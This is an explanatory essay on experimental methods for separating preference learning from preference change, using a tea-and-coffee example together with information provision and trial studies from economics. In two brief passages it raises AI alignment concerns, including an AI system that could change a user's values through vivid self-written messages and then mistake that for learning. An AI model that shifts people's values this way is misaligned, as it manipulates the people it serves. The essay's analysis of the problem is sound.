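# Interventions and probes that separate preference learning from preference change

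## Two explanations for the same change in behaviour

Preference learning and preference change are two explanations for why a person starts to choose differently. In preference learning, the person's values stay fixed while their beliefs about which options satisfy those values improve, whereas in preference change the values themselves change. Economists, psychologists, philosophers and machine-learning researchers try to infer what people want from what they choose, but a record of choices often fits both explanations equally well. Telling the two apart usually requires an intervention, such as giving the person information or letting them try an option, and observing how they respond.

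Suppose Maya has either tea or coffee every afternoon. She chooses tea on 20% of days in January and 80% of days in June.

A common way to turn frequencies like these into values is the logistic choice rule:

P(tea) = 1 / (1 + exp(−d))

Here d is the value Maya perceives in tea minus the value she perceives in coffee. When d is zero, she picks each drink half the time, and as d rises, she picks tea more often. Solving for d gives d = ln(P / (1 − P)), so d is about −1.39 for January's 20% and +1.39 for June's 80%. The units have meaning only within this rule, where a gap of 1.39 produces odds of four to one.

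The rule has randomness in it because people are inconsistent. Davidson and Marschak (1958), in *Experimental Tests of a Stochastic Decision Theory*, started from the fact that a person offered the same options twice, in apparently the same circumstances, does not always choose the same one. They inferred that the more reliably someone picks one option over another, the larger the gap in value between them. This method fails when the choice never varies. People always take six cents over five and always take a large sum over nothing, so the two gaps would be equal, which Davidson and Marschak thought absurd. Similarly, if Maya had drunk tea every day in June, the formula would make d infinite. Logistic rules became standard in economics after Daniel McFadden devised his multinomial logit model in the 1970s, as Lenfant (2018) recounts in *Probabilising the consumer*.

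### How both accounts fit Maya's choices

The word "perceived" causes the trouble, because the value Maya perceives in a drink depends both on what she believes the drink will do and on how much she cares about that. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Belief* entry defines a belief as the attitude of regarding something as true. A person's reward function is the rule that rates how good each outcome is for them, by their own values. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) draws a similar distinction between mental states that inform us about what the world is like and those that inform us about what it ought to be like.

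Suppose Maya has reasons for and against drinking coffee. It tastes better to her than tea, by 1.39, but it really does make her lose some sleep. Two explanations then produce the same numbers.

| Account | Month | Does she believe coffee costs her sleep? | Value she puts on that sleep | Perceived gap d | P(tea) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference learning | January | No | 2.78 | −1.39 | 20% |
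| Preference learning | June | Yes | 2.78 | +1.39 | 80% |
| Preference change | January | Yes | 0 | −1.39 | 20% |
| Preference change | June | Yes | 2.78 | +1.39 | 80% |

On the learning account, tea was always better for Maya by 1.39, and she had learned this by June. On the preference-change account, she knew her own values and the facts from the start. Coffee really was better for her by 1.39 in January, but then she came to care about sleep.

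The two accounts are observationally equivalent because they assign the same probability to every observed choice. If Maya drank tea on 6 of January's 31 days and 24 of June's 30, the probability of that exact sequence of drinks is a product of 61 terms, each 0.2 or 0.8, and both accounts assign the same term to each day. Data from the months in between would not distinguish them either. If her tea drinking rose gradually through the spring, she may have grown steadily more convinced that coffee was keeping her awake, or she may have always been sure of it and gradually come to mind the lost sleep more.

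People can be wrong about their own tastes, so preference learning includes learning about oneself. *Preference Discovery* describes someone who starts with a mistaken impression of celeriac and might have missed a lifetime of enjoying it if nobody had induced her to try some. By the definitions above, her tastes did not change, because her reward function favoured celeriac the whole time and she had a false belief about it. Her friends would probably say that her tastes changed.

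The distinction doesn't matter to somebody who only wants to predict Maya's order in July. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) makes much the same point about inverse reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that infers a goal from behaviour. Whether the inferred preferences are the true ones hardly matters if the aim is to imitate someone, but it matters a great deal if the aim is to understand what motivates them. On the learning account, the friend who talked Maya into tea in January was doing her a favour, whereas on the preference-change account the friend was pushing her towards a drink she had good reason to refuse.

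AI assistants face the same question. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who has health problems and tells her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that and order fast food. If Alice has since learned that her diet was never the problem, her later request is better informed. If her values have changed, the assistant has to decide whether to follow her earlier values or her later ones. The paper's formal model cannot separate these cases, because it combines preferences, beliefs and emotions into a single "cognitive state". That suits the paper's purpose, which is to study how AI systems come to influence people.

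### An old problem, and why more data does not solve it

Marschak had named the two unknowns three years before his paper with Davidson, in the title of a seven-page discussion paper, *Suggested Experiments on Tastes and Beliefs* (1955).

Much of economics went another way and assumed one of the unknowns. Manski (2004), in *Measuring Expectations*, describes the usual practice: assume that people's expectations are objectively correct, and then read their preferences off their choices. He illustrates the danger with the ultimatum game, in which a proposer offers to share a sum of money and a responder either accepts the split or rejects it, leaving both with nothing. Proposers often offer half, and experimenters have taken this as evidence that people care about fairness. Manski works out what six kinds of proposer would do. Three want only their own money and three care equally about both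 players' payoffs, and within each group the three differ in how likely they think the responder is to accept. With $12 to divide, the best offers are these:

| Proposer's belief about acceptance | Wants own money only | Cares about both payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Chance rises from 1/2 to 1 as the offer goes from $0 to $6 | $3 | $6 |
| Chance rises from 0 to 1 as the offer goes from $0 to $6 | $6 | $6 |
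| Chance rises from 0 to 1 as the offer goes from $0 to $12 | $6 | $8 |

Four of the six proposers offer an even split, and two of those four are purely selfish. An even offer is therefore weak evidence of fairness unless the researcher also knows what the proposer expected. Researchers can also miss a preference that people do have. Manski shows that a researcher who is wrong about how young people form expectations about the earnings from schooling may wrongly conclude that young people do not care about the money.

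Attributing a change in behaviour to new information is no safer than attributing it to a change of tastes. Lenfant quotes the psychologist George Katona, who complained in 1953 that economists could put any failed prediction of utility theory down to a change of tastes. Someone who assumes that tastes are fixed can put the same failures down to new information, since there is nearly always something the person might have learned.

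A longer record will not settle it either. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) gives a short proof using two possible worlds that generate exactly the same records but differ in which action the person really prefers. Any method of guessing from the records will make the same guesses, equally often, in both worlds. Its chances of being right in the two worlds therefore add up to at most one, so in at least one world it is wrong at least half the time. In Maya's case, the drink that suited her better in January was tea on the learning account and coffee on the preference-change account, and a method that uses only her choices cannot guarantee better accuracy than a coin toss. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) reaches a related result about detecting bias, showing that for every biased user there is some world in which an unbiased user would act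 in exactly the same way.

The coin-toss result applies only to passive records. We could still tell the two explanations apart using interventions, reliable statements from the person, or good reasons to rule out one of the worlds.

### Other explanations a probe has to exclude

Random error could also explain a change in behaviour, besides learning and preference change. If Maya's d had stayed at −1.39 all year, an observer who checked one day in January and one in June would still have a 16% chance of seeing coffee and then tea. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) points to evidence that people's judgements fluctuate over time even when conditions are stable. But random error is a poor explanation of Maya's choices over whole months. If she were indifferent throughout and each day were independent, the chance of six or fewer tea days in January would be less than 1 in 2,000, and the chance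 of 24 or more in June would be about 1 in 1,400. A change in how erratic she is wouldn't explain the switch either, because more noise moves choices towards 50% and less noise moves them away from it, but neither moves them from one side of 50% to the other.

Attention is harder to rule out. Maya may always have known that coffee reduced her sleep, and valued that sleep at 2.78, but never thought about it when making coffee. In Dietrich and List's *A Model of Non-Informational Preference Change* (2011), each option has a value on several dimensions, and a person adds up only the dimensions that are salient to them at the time. Maya's d is −1.39 when only taste is salient and +1.39 when sleep is too. Dietrich and List give the example of car buyers who lost interest in SUVs once climate change became a political issue, although everyone had always known that SUVs burn a lot of fuel. They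 class such shifts as preference change. There is a case for distinguishing these shifts from preference change, since the value attached to each dimension stays fixed in their model and a reminder might be enough to produce or undo the shift.

Circumstances can change as well. The office may have bought worse coffee, or the June weather may be hot. Maya's options are then different, but her beliefs and values may be unchanged. The distinction between changed circumstances and changed preferences is less clear when the circumstance is inside the person. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, collect evidence that hunger and arousal alter how people weigh risk and delay, and that people who planned to wait for a larger reward often switch to the immediate one as the moment approaches. People receive no new information in either case, and Kanwal and Tran count both as preference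 change. One could also write a reward function that takes hunger as an input, so that a hungry person has the same values as before but is in a different state. Both descriptions are valid, but an experimenter has to choose one beforehand, or one reader will count the same result as preference change and another as changed circumstances.

### The basic rule, and what a probe needs

As a basic rule, a change in behaviour points to learning if it is a response to new information, and to preference change if there was no new information.

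Dietrich and List argue that a person's fundamental preferences can change. Standard rational choice theory, as they describe it, holds these preferences fixed and allows only a person's information to change. Their counterexample is a businessman who survives a plane crash and gives the rest of his life to charity. A defender of the standard theory can reply that the crash taught him something, but Dietrich and List answer that this reply requires crediting people with beliefs about an inflated and unnatural set of possibilities. Their better argument is probably that such changes can go in either direction. It is hard to say what a poor person has learned if they grow rich and stop caring about poverty while still remembering every fact about it.

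A probe is an action or question chosen because the rival explanations predict different responses to it. Suppose someone had told Maya in January, truthfully and convincingly, that coffee was keeping her awake. On the learning account, she didn't know this, so her tea drinking should have jumped from 20% to 80%. On the preference-change account, she already knew and did not care, so it should have stayed at 20%. Each cup of tea after the message would be four times as likely on the learning account. Manski's own remedy, asking people for their subjective probabilities, would also work here. Someone could have asked Maya in January how likely it was that coffee was keeping her awake.

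The same message in June would not distinguish the two accounts. By then both describe a woman who knows about the sleep and cares about it, and they predict the same response to anything she hears about coffee. They differ only about the past, so a probe that comes after the change needs evidence about the past, for instance from her memory of what she knew in January.

A well-chosen question can also stop beliefs from affecting the comparison. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) simulates two humans who want the same thing from a robot but disagree about how it can best achieve it, so they choose differently between stretches of its behaviour. An algorithm using a logistic choice rule recovers the same reward function from both humans. It learns faster when the two stretches in a pair end in the same state, because the human's beliefs about what happens next then affect both equally.

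That algorithm succeeds because it starts with a correct model of how beliefs enter into choices. No one has such a model for real people, and Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that it can't be inferred from behaviour alone. More than one combination of reward function and planning method fits what an agent does, even across many environments, and a preference for simple explanations does not resolve the ambiguity. A response to a probe is also behaviour, so their result applies to probes too. Inferring people's preferences therefore requires some assumption about how they reason that doesn't come from the data.

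The basic rule relies on several such assumptions. One is that the experimenter knows what counts as new information, but Maya could learn without a message, by gradually noticing that she sleeps badly after coffee, and an observer would see her behaviour shift with no apparent information behind it. Another is that she believes the message. A third is that the message doesn't change her values, though a vivid enough account of the effects of poor sleep might make her care about sleep for the first time. And if she already knew that coffee affected her sleep and cared about it, but never thought of it when making a drink, the January message would lead her to choose tea on 80% of days, exactly as learning would.

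## Supplying information and watching whether choices move

Asking Maya what she believed, before the message and again after it, would rule out some of these explanations. If she already knew that coffee cost her sleep, her answer would stay the same while her drinks changed, so she could not have learned it from the message. Economists run experiments on this principle, usually with hundreds of people at a time, and call them information provision experiments. Haaland, Roth and Wohlfart (2023), in *Designing Information Provision Experiments*, review their use in fields from finance to health economics and give advice on running them. The basic design has four steps:

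1. Ask each person what they believe, and record what they choose.
2. Pick some of the people at random and give them a message.
3. Ask everyone about their beliefs again.
4. Record everyone's choices again.

Because of the random selection in step 2, anything else that might alter choices in the meantime, such as hot weather or answering the same questions twice, would affect people with and without the message alike. Any difference that emerges between the two groups, beyond what chance would produce, therefore comes from the message.

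### Why the experimenter has to ask about beliefs

Suppose Maya is unsure whether coffee costs her sleep, and p is the probability she gives it. With the sleep still worth 2.78 to her, the gap between tea and coffee is

d = −1.39 + 2.78p

A message can change p. If her values stay fixed, nothing else in the formula can move, so

change in d = value weight × change in belief

where the value weight is the 2.78. Say a message raises p from 0 to 0.5. Then d rises from −1.39 to 0, and Maya goes from choosing tea on 20% of days to choosing it on 50%. An experimenter who had measured both changes could divide 1.39 by 0.5 and recover the 2.78.

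Maya's choices alone would not show how much she values sleep, because they also depend on how far she believed the message. Someone who valued her sleep half as much as Maya does, at 1.39, but found the message completely convincing would also go from 20% to 50%. If the message did not change someone's choices, she might not care about sleep, or she might not have believed the message at all.

The experimenter can use this weight to test whether values stayed fixed. Suppose the January experiment gives 2.78, and by June Maya is certain that coffee costs her sleep. If her values haven't changed, she should drink tea on 80% of days, which corresponds to a d of 1.39. If she drinks it on 95% of days instead, d is 2.94. Her beliefs about sleep don't explain the difference of 1.55, and a change in values is one possible explanation.

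### Earnings and taste in the choice of a degree

Students who expect to earn a lot from an economics degree are more likely to choose one. They may want the money, or they may like economics and, perhaps because they like it, expect to earn a lot from it. Wiswall and Zafar (2011), in *Determinants of College Major Choice*, tried to separate these explanations with an information experiment on undergraduates at New York University.

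The 488 students in the final sample first estimated their chances of graduating in each of four groups of subjects and of dropping out. For each outcome, they also predicted their earnings, how much they would work and what their future marriage would be like, and rated their own ability. Wiswall and Zafar then showed them statistics on what American workers and graduates earn. Many of the students had been badly wrong. On average, they had overestimated the pay of women with economics or business degrees by 31%. The students then answered the questions about themselves again.

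The analysis treats a student's odds of choosing a subject over humanities as the result of measured expectations and an unmeasured taste:

log odds = value of expected earnings and other measured prospects + taste for the subject + error

Students gave their before and after answers only minutes apart, so Wiswall and Zafar assume that each student's tastes stayed the same. Subtracting the first equation from the second then removes taste and leaves the change in expectations to explain the change in odds.

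Wiswall and Zafar first compared students with one another, using only their first answers, and found that expecting 1% more pay in a subject went with 1.6% higher odds of choosing it. When they compared each student's answers before and after the information, the increase was only 0.15%. The second estimate is imprecise (p = 0.14), although it rose to 0.275% and became statistically significant when they dropped cases where students had revised their expected pay by more than $50,000. Much of the apparent attraction of money in the first comparison seems to have come from students who expected high pay in subjects they already liked.

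Taste accounted for most of the students' choices of subject, far more than expected earnings did. Wiswall and Zafar started from a model in which every subject was equally likely, then added the students' beliefs one kind at a time. Adding beliefs about earnings raised the average odds of choosing economics or business over humanities only from 1 to 1.04.

But "taste" here means whatever the measured beliefs don't explain. It includes the trouble of switching subjects partway through a degree, which is why third-year students appear to have stronger tastes than first-years. It also includes any belief the survey left out, so a student who wrongly thinks engineering lectures are dull would count as having a distaste for engineering. The experiment gives good evidence that expected pay was a small part of these students' reasons, but much weaker evidence that the rest of their reasons were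 values.

It also does not test whether values stayed fixed, since the subtraction only works if they did. Wiswall and Zafar acknowledge that the earnings figures might have "primed" students to give pay more prominence, or changed their beliefs about parts of a career that the survey did not cover. A separate group of students answered the questions about themselves twice without seeing any figures, and their answers were almost perfectly consistent, so careless answering is unlikely to explain the revisions. However, every student in the main sample had seen all the figures by the end, so the main estimates cannot separate the effect of the figures' content from the effect of having just read about pay.

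Another approach measures beliefs without trying to change them. Costanigro and Onozaka (2020), in *A Belief‐Preference Model of Choice for Experience and Credence Goods*, studied food, whose quality shoppers often can't judge until they eat it, and sometimes can't judge even afterward. Participants in their online experiment sorted products by quality and also chose between products. The sorting provided an estimate of each person's beliefs about quality, and given those beliefs, the choices showed how much they cared about it. This method can reveal, for example, that two shoppers agree about how good a cheese is and differ only in what they want from it. Because participants receive no new information about the products, the method can't show how they would respond to it.

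### Reminders that act like news

Researchers who study students or shoppers can't check their estimates, because they don't know how much anyone really values money or freshness. Conlon (2025), in *Inattention, Information Provision, and (Failures of) Revealed Preference*, avoided this problem by setting the values himself. He paid participants according to the options they picked, so he knew what every feature of every option was worth to them. Economists call these induced values.

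Each of the 590 participants made 80 choices between Option A and Option B. One choice, drawn at random, determined their bonus. Option A was a sum of money plus a lottery that paid $1 or $2 if five dice added up to 12 or less. Option B was some pennies, nickels and dimes plus three coloured boxes. Each box was worth 0, 10 or 20 cents depending on how much the participant had earlier said they liked its colour, which made the values easy to remember. At the end, 74% of participants could give the value of every coin and every colour.

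Conlon uses a model that adds attention to the value weights and beliefs of the earlier formula:

perceived value = sum over features of: value weight × [attention × belief + (1 − attention) × default]

Attention runs from 0 to 1. The default is the level a person uses for a feature they ignore. If Maya gives no attention to sleep and her default is zero, she chooses her drink as if coffee had no effect on sleep, whatever she would say if asked.

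In this model, people's response to a change in a feature is the product of how much they value the feature, how much they attend to it, and how fully their beliefs reflect the change. A researcher who sees only a weak response can't tell which of the three is low. Here, Conlon knew the values and had checked the beliefs, so low attention was the remaining explanation.

It was very uneven, even before he gave anyone a message. An extra ten cents should have had about the same effect wherever it came from. Adding it to Option A's stated sum changed the chance of choosing A by 12.8 percentage points. Adding it to Option B's coins changed the chance of choosing B by 9.6 points, and adding it to B's boxes changed that chance by 4.5. The lottery, which the choice screen did not mention, had an effect of just 1.4 points. The pattern was much the same among participants who knew all the values.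 Participants also responded less to a feature that stayed the same in every choice than to features that varied, although in the full sample this difference could have been chance (p = 0.08). If it is real, an unchanging fact about a daily choice, such as what coffee does to Maya's sleep, may be especially easy to neglect.

After the first 20 choices, most participants began to see messages about one feature of Option B, such as "Remember, 12 pennies add $0.12!" Conlon had told them that he picked the feature at random and that it was no more important than the others, and he tested whether they understood. The messages still raised the effect of ten cents in that feature on choices from 7.4 points to 12.5, an increase of 69%. Among participants who knew all the values anyway, the increase was 77%.

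Much of this attention came at the expense of other features. The combined response to them fell by 3.8 points, about three quarters of the chosen feature's gain. The messages also made participants about 2 points more likely to choose Option B overall, although on average they contained neither good nor bad news about it. This suggests that people had been treating neglected features as worth nothing, rather than assuming an average value.

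For the last 20 choices, Conlon tested a case where attention and beliefs should push choices in opposite directions. On average, participants thought they had a 27% chance of winning Option A's lottery, but the true chance was about 10%. He reminded one group of participants about the lottery and told them the true odds. This was bad news about Option A for most of them, yet they chose it 5.1 percentage points more often than participants who saw no message.

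In the model, this can happen when the message also draws attention to the lottery. With a $1 prize, the lottery is worth 27 cents at the odds participants expected, but someone who gives it only a fifth of her full attention, with a default of zero, counts it as 5.4 cents. After the message it is worth 10 cents, and if she now gives it her full attention, she counts all 10. The lottery then weighs more in her decision, even though she thinks it is worth less.

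Another group saw a nearly identical message without the odds and chose Option A 9.1 points more often than people who saw no message. So the reminder alone raised demand by 9.1 points, and adding the bad news about the odds reduced that increase by 4.0 points, to 5.1. A researcher who saw only the 5.1-point rise, and did not already know that people want to win money, might conclude that people prefer worse odds.

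### Choosing the comparison group

The misleading result came from comparing people who saw a message with people who saw nothing, known as a passive control group. This comparison measures the combined effect of new beliefs and redirected attention, which can work in opposite directions, as the lottery shows.

An active control group receives a message of the same form with different content. Suppose one good study finds that an afternoon coffee shortens sleep by ten minutes, and another finds that it shortens sleep by an hour. An experimenter could pick one of the studies at random for each person and describe it truthfully. Both messages would bring sleep to mind. If people who read about the hour then drink more tea than people who read about the ten minutes, they are responding to the content, and they must care about sleep at least a little.

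This gets the direction right, but not necessarily the size. A preference is always relative to something else, such as sleep relative to taste, and a message about sleep draws attention to sleep and away from taste. An active control experiment therefore tends to exaggerate how much people care about sleep relative to taste, unless they had neglected sleep so much that they still underweighted it after the message.

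Conlon proposes "parallel active control-group experiments," which are two active control experiments run side by side. In Maya's case, one experiment would give people different messages about sleep, and the other would give them different messages about taste. The experimenter would then compare how strongly people respond to sleep when reading about sleep with how strongly they respond to taste when reading about taste. If both kinds of message draw the same attention to their subject, the effect of attention cancels out, and the ratio of the two responses gives the true relative preference.

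He could test all this on his own data. Ten cents in a box was worth the same as ten cents in a coin, so a sound method should estimate the relative value of boxes as 1.

| Method | Estimated value of boxes relative to coins (truth: 1) |
|---|---|
| Choices with no messages | 0.53 |
| Active control, messages about a box | 1.47 |
| Active control, messages about a coin | 0.31 |
| Parallel active controls | 1.11 |

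The estimates from the two active control experiments differ by a factor of nearly five, purely because the messages were about different features. The parallel estimate is close to the truth, and the remaining error could be chance (p = 0.27), though the evidence of a small error is slightly stronger among participants who knew all the values (p = 0.07). The method depends on the two kinds of message drawing equal attention. Conlon could check this because he had set the values himself. Someone studying sleep and coffee could not, and a message about lost sleep may well draw more attention than one about flavour.

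An ordinary active control is enough to find out whether Maya cared about her sleep at all in January, since someone with no interest in sleep would respond the same way to an hour as to ten minutes. It is less useful for finding out whether she cared more in June than in January, because value and attention multiply each other in the model. If her attention to sleep doubled between the two experiments, the results would look as if she valued sleep twice as much. If the parallel design were repeated in both months, a change in the ratio of sleep to taste would be decent evidence of preference change.

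The way an effect fades can also help distinguish learning from a shift in attention. Conlon stopped the messages for some participants after 20 choices, and over the next 20 they responded to the feature just as strongly as people who were still seeing messages about it. But when he replaced the messages with ones about a different feature, the original effect disappeared. People still knew what a dime was worth, so their attention must have moved away from the first feature. An experimenter could copy this by following a message about sleep with one about something else. If Maya had learned something, she should still know it afterwards, and asking her would confirm that. If the message had only reminded her, she might well go back to coffee.

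In early 2012, about a year and a half after their experiment, Wiswall and Zafar surveyed some of their students again. The students' expectations and plans were still closer to the answers they had given after seeing the figures than to their original ones. A passing attention effect would be unlikely to last that long, so this is some evidence that the students learned something. However, a student might have changed course because they were briefly preoccupied with pay, then stayed on the new course because switching back was hard.

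### When information changes the experience

So far, the message has changed only what someone believes or notices about an option. With food and drink, it can also affect how the option tastes. Lee, Frederick and Ariely (2006), in *Try it, you'll like it*, had people in a pub compare ordinary beer with "MIT brew", which was the same beer plus a few drops of balsamic vinegar. One group never learned about the vinegar, another learned about it before tasting, and a third just after tasting but before saying which beer they preferred.

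Telling people that a beer contained vinegar significantly reduced their preference for it only when they heard before tasting. If people had counted the vinegar as one more reason against the beer, the timing should have made no difference, because they all had the same facts when they gave their answer. Lee and colleagues concluded that the information had changed the experience itself, rather than making people reinterpret it afterwards.

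Most people who tasted the beers blind preferred the one with vinegar, while 80% of a separate group, whom the researchers only surveyed, expected plain beer to taste better. In ordinary preference learning, a sip would correct this false belief about vinegar, but for some of the people who knew about the vinegar, it seems to have confirmed the belief. Their values need not have changed, since they may all have wanted whichever beer tasted better, and the warning changed which one did.

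This breaks the rule that the change in an option's appeal equals the value weight times the change in belief. The rule treats a belief as a forecast of an outcome, but here the belief also helps to cause the outcome. Similarly, hearing that coffee ruins sleep could make Maya lie awake worrying about the coffee she had drunk, so her new belief would be true partly because someone had told her.

*The Effects of Expectations on Perception* (Williams, 2007) raises several doubts about the beer experiment. The names may have affected people's choices, since someone told only that one beer is Budweiser and the other is MIT brew may expect good things of the mysterious one, and learning about the vinegar removes the mystery. People who dreaded the vinegar might also have swallowed quickly to avoid tasting it. The comparison of timings shows that something happened during the tasting, but not whether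 the beer tasted different or people just tasted it less carefully. Averages may also hide opposite reactions, because some drinkers presumably like the idea of vinegar.

Williams ran his own version at a free lemonade stand in Somerville, Massachusetts. Passers-by tried regular lemonade and a slightly diluted version, and he called both simply "samples of lemonade". Among people who never learned the difference, 50% chose the diluted version, compared with 54% of those who learned it before tasting and 60% of those who learned it afterwards. None of these differences was statistically significant.

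This is a weak challenge to the beer result. Only 75 people gave a usable answer, and "diluted" may not be bad news to someone who has stopped for a drink during a run. The men's choices followed a pattern like the one in the pub, but only five men were in the group that learned the difference after tasting, so that is weak evidence too. The best reading of the two experiments is that information can change an experience, at least when the information is as off-putting as vinegar in beer, and that nobody has shown how common this is.

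### When a response, or the lack of one, misleads

Under the basic rule, a change in choices counts as learning if it follows new information. Conlon's reminders show that attention can produce the same change without any learning. When he asked participants how they had made their choices, only 7 of the 590 mentioned the messages, so their own accounts would have done little to reveal this.

Persuasion is another possible cause, since a vivid enough message could make Maya start caring about sleep. An active control group would not reveal this if both versions of the message were equally vivid. Both would make people care more, so the difference between the groups would measure how much people value sleep after reading the message rather than before. If Maya had not cared about sleep in January, she would look as if she always had, and the experimenter would report preference learning when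 the message had in fact changed her preference. An AI system that writes its own messages could make the same mistake.

As a precaution, researchers can state the fact as drily as possible. They can also give some people a dry version and others a vivid version of the same fact, then ask both groups what they now believe. If the groups hold the same beliefs about coffee and sleep but those who read the vivid version drink more tea, the vividness has affected their attention or their values. Attention effects seem to be fragile, so a later message on another subject could help to show which it affected.

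The rule is just as unreliable when people don't respond. If Maya keeps drinking coffee after the message, she may not care about sleep, but she may also have disbelieved the message or already known it. Her stated beliefs before and after the message will usually show which explanation is right. If she already knew, she will have said so beforehand, and if she disbelieved the message, she will give the same low probability as before.

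Partial disbelief is common and often reasonable. When Wiswall and Zafar's students learned they had underestimated average pay in a subject by 10%, they raised their forecasts of their own pay by only about 0.8%. They probably thought, with some justification, that national averages said little about them. Maya might likewise accept that coffee keeps most people awake but think she is an exception. An experimenter therefore has to ask what she thinks coffee does to her. One who asked only about coffee in general would record a large change in belief and no change in choice, and would wrongly conclude that she didn't value her sleep.

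Someone who believes the message and cares about its subject may still do nothing because acting on it is too much trouble. About a third of the students did not change their stated chances of graduating in any subject, and some of them may have found switching too difficult to consider. A response can also be too small to detect, or two effects can cancel. If Conlon's reminder had raised demand for the lottery by 4 points instead of 9, the bad news would have cancelled the increase, and the message would have appeared to have no effect. Responses can also cancel in an average if the message moves people who had been too optimistic in one direction and people who had been too pessimistic in the other.

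The other half of the rule counts a change as preference change if no new information came before it. But Maya may have learned without any message, perhaps by working out from facts she already had that her bad nights always followed a late coffee. People need time to think through what follows from what they know, though economists often treat them as knowing it already. Even a survey question can prompt this thinking, so it helps to have a comparison group that answers the questions but gets no message.

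Repeating the belief questions every few weeks would detect much of this private learning. If Maya's estimate of the chance that coffee makes her lose sleep rose through the spring as she drank more tea, learning would be a good explanation for the switch, even though nobody had told her anything. If the estimate stayed flat, learning about sleep would be a poor explanation, though she might have learned something the experimenter never thought to ask about, such as that she enjoys tea more than she expected. Some of these beliefs are also hard to ask about in a survey or correct with a message. For example, someone who has never eaten celeriac can read many accurate descriptions of it and still not know whether she will like it.

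## Having the person try an option

If a person has never eaten celeriac, neither she nor anyone else has observed whether she likes it. She can guess from similar foods, and the guess may be good if she has eaten a lot of celery and parsnips. As *Preference Discovery* recounts, the economist Charles Plott proposed in 1996 that people often have to find out their own tastes by consuming things.

A trial probe gives people experience with an option they haven't tried. The experimenter gives the option to some randomly chosen people, or pays them to take it for a while, and then lets everyone choose freely. People who try celeriac unprompted mostly expected to like it, so the selection has to be random. The gift or payment helps because trying something new usually means giving up something the person already knows is good.

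### What learning and its rivals predict

Suppose someone gives Maya a fortnight's supply of smoked tea, which she has never drunk. She expects to enjoy it at about 4 out of 10, but she would actually enjoy it at 8 on average, with some variation from cup to cup. A standard formula for learning from noisy evidence, which follows from Bayes' rule when the uncertainties have bell-shaped distributions, is

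new estimate = old estimate + ρ × (enjoyment of this cup − old estimate)

ρ = k / (k + h)

Here k is the variance of Maya's uncertainty about her average enjoyment, and h is the variance in enjoyment from one cup to the next. Each cup reduces k to (1 − ρ) times its previous value. If k starts out equal to h, ρ is 1/2 for the first cup, 1/3 for the second and 1/4 for the third. If she enjoys all three cups at a typical level of 8, her estimate rises from 4 to 6, then to 6.7, then to 7.

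She already knows ordinary coffee well, so for coffee k might be only a ninth of h, which makes ρ 1/10. A cup four points better than she expected would then raise her estimate by 0.4. Learning should therefore produce large early shifts for unfamiliar options, smaller shifts as evidence accumulates, and little shift for familiar ones.

Habit and acquired taste, by contrast, should both strengthen with exposure and may fade after it stops. With a habit, Maya reaches for the smoked tea because she has done so every afternoon for two weeks, though she may not value it any more than before. With an acquired taste, drinking the tea makes her enjoy it more, so the twentieth cup gives her a pleasure that the first could not have given. This is a preference change by the definitions used here.

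### Learning when values cannot change

In *Preference Discovery*, the economists Delaney, Jacobson and Moenig created a game in which people could learn their preferences but the preferences could not change. They recruited 646 people online. In each round, a participant had enough money for three or six equally priced items and could buy bread or whichever of ten made-up fruits were available. Bread was always worth 65 points, and each fruit had a fixed value for each participant, between 50 and 80 points. Participants received cash for their points at the end.

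Participants started with a guess about each fruit's value, which the experimenters made by adding a random error to the true value. The error could be as large as 25 points for some participants and 49 for others. Buying one unit of a fruit revealed its true value. The game lasted 10 rounds for some participants and 20 for others.

In the 20-round games, participants discovered the value of about one fruit per round in rounds 2 to 6, but only 0.08 per round in rounds 15 to 18. Three quarters of them bought nothing new in the last five rounds. Learning predicts this pattern of early movement followed by stability, and no preference change occurred in these games that could have produced it.

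Delaney and colleagues also counted choice reversals, where someone who had bought more of one fruit than another later did the opposite. They report that reversals happened mainly in early rounds, but their analysis of all rounds found no trend. When they left out the first five rounds, the chance of a reversal fell by about 0.6 percentage points per round. They prefer the second analysis because a reversal requires an earlier choice, so few can occur at the start. That is reasonable, but a trend that appears only after excluding rounds is weaker evidence than the slowdown in trying new fruits. Some reversals were probably mistakes, since in 21% of choices participants bought something they had tried while passing over something they knew to be worth more.

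People's choices could become stable before they had discovered what they liked. By the end, only half of the participants with 20 rounds and 16% of those with 10 rounds had tried everything. The fruits they missed tended to appear rarely, have low starting guesses, or appear alongside more attractive items. People with less money or fewer rounds also tried less. About a third of the 20-round participants had tried every fruit that looked better than bread but had missed at least one that was actually better. A participant could skip a fruit worth 78 points indefinitely if its starting guess was 55, and her choices would still look settled.

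This leaves people too pessimistic about what they haven't tried. Someone who overrates a fruit buys it and discovers the mistake, but someone who underrates it doesn't buy it and so never finds out. Participants' starting guesses were right on average, but by round 20 the fruits they hadn't tried were worth about 15 points more than participants believed. If an experimenter had then made everyone taste one of these fruits, the average opinion of it would have risen through learning alone. So a rise in an option's popularity after a trial is not in itself evidence of an acquired taste.

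### Learning by listening

Discovering a taste is usually harder than buying one fruit and reading its value off a screen. In a more realistic experiment in Paris, 140 people, mostly university students, each chose 50 times between four styles of music. After each choice, they heard a one-minute sample of the style and rated it out of 10. For 68 of them, the styles were pop/rock, classical, rap/R&B and jazz/blues. The other 72 chose between traditional music from Africa, America, Europe and Asia, which was unfamiliar to most of them. To encourage honest ratings, the experimenters gave each person a recording of ten tracks chosen using their ratings.

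The experimenters modelled this as a multi-armed bandit problem, named after slot machines. A gambler faces several machines, doesn't know which pays best, and can learn about a machine only by playing it. She has to balance playing her current favourite against exploring the others. In the model, listeners update their estimates by the same formula as Maya, but they can also grow tired of a style:

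enjoyment = taste for the style + α / (1 + n) + variation between tracks

Here n is how many times the person has heard the style in the experiment, including this time. When α is positive, enjoyment declines with repetition, which economists call satiation. The estimate of α for the familiar styles together was 1.84, which adds 0.92 points to the first hearing but only 0.31 to the fifth. α could also be negative, which would mean that enjoyment grows with repetition, as with an acquired taste. The estimates showed no clear evidence of this for any style, although 50 minutes of music may be too little to produce it.

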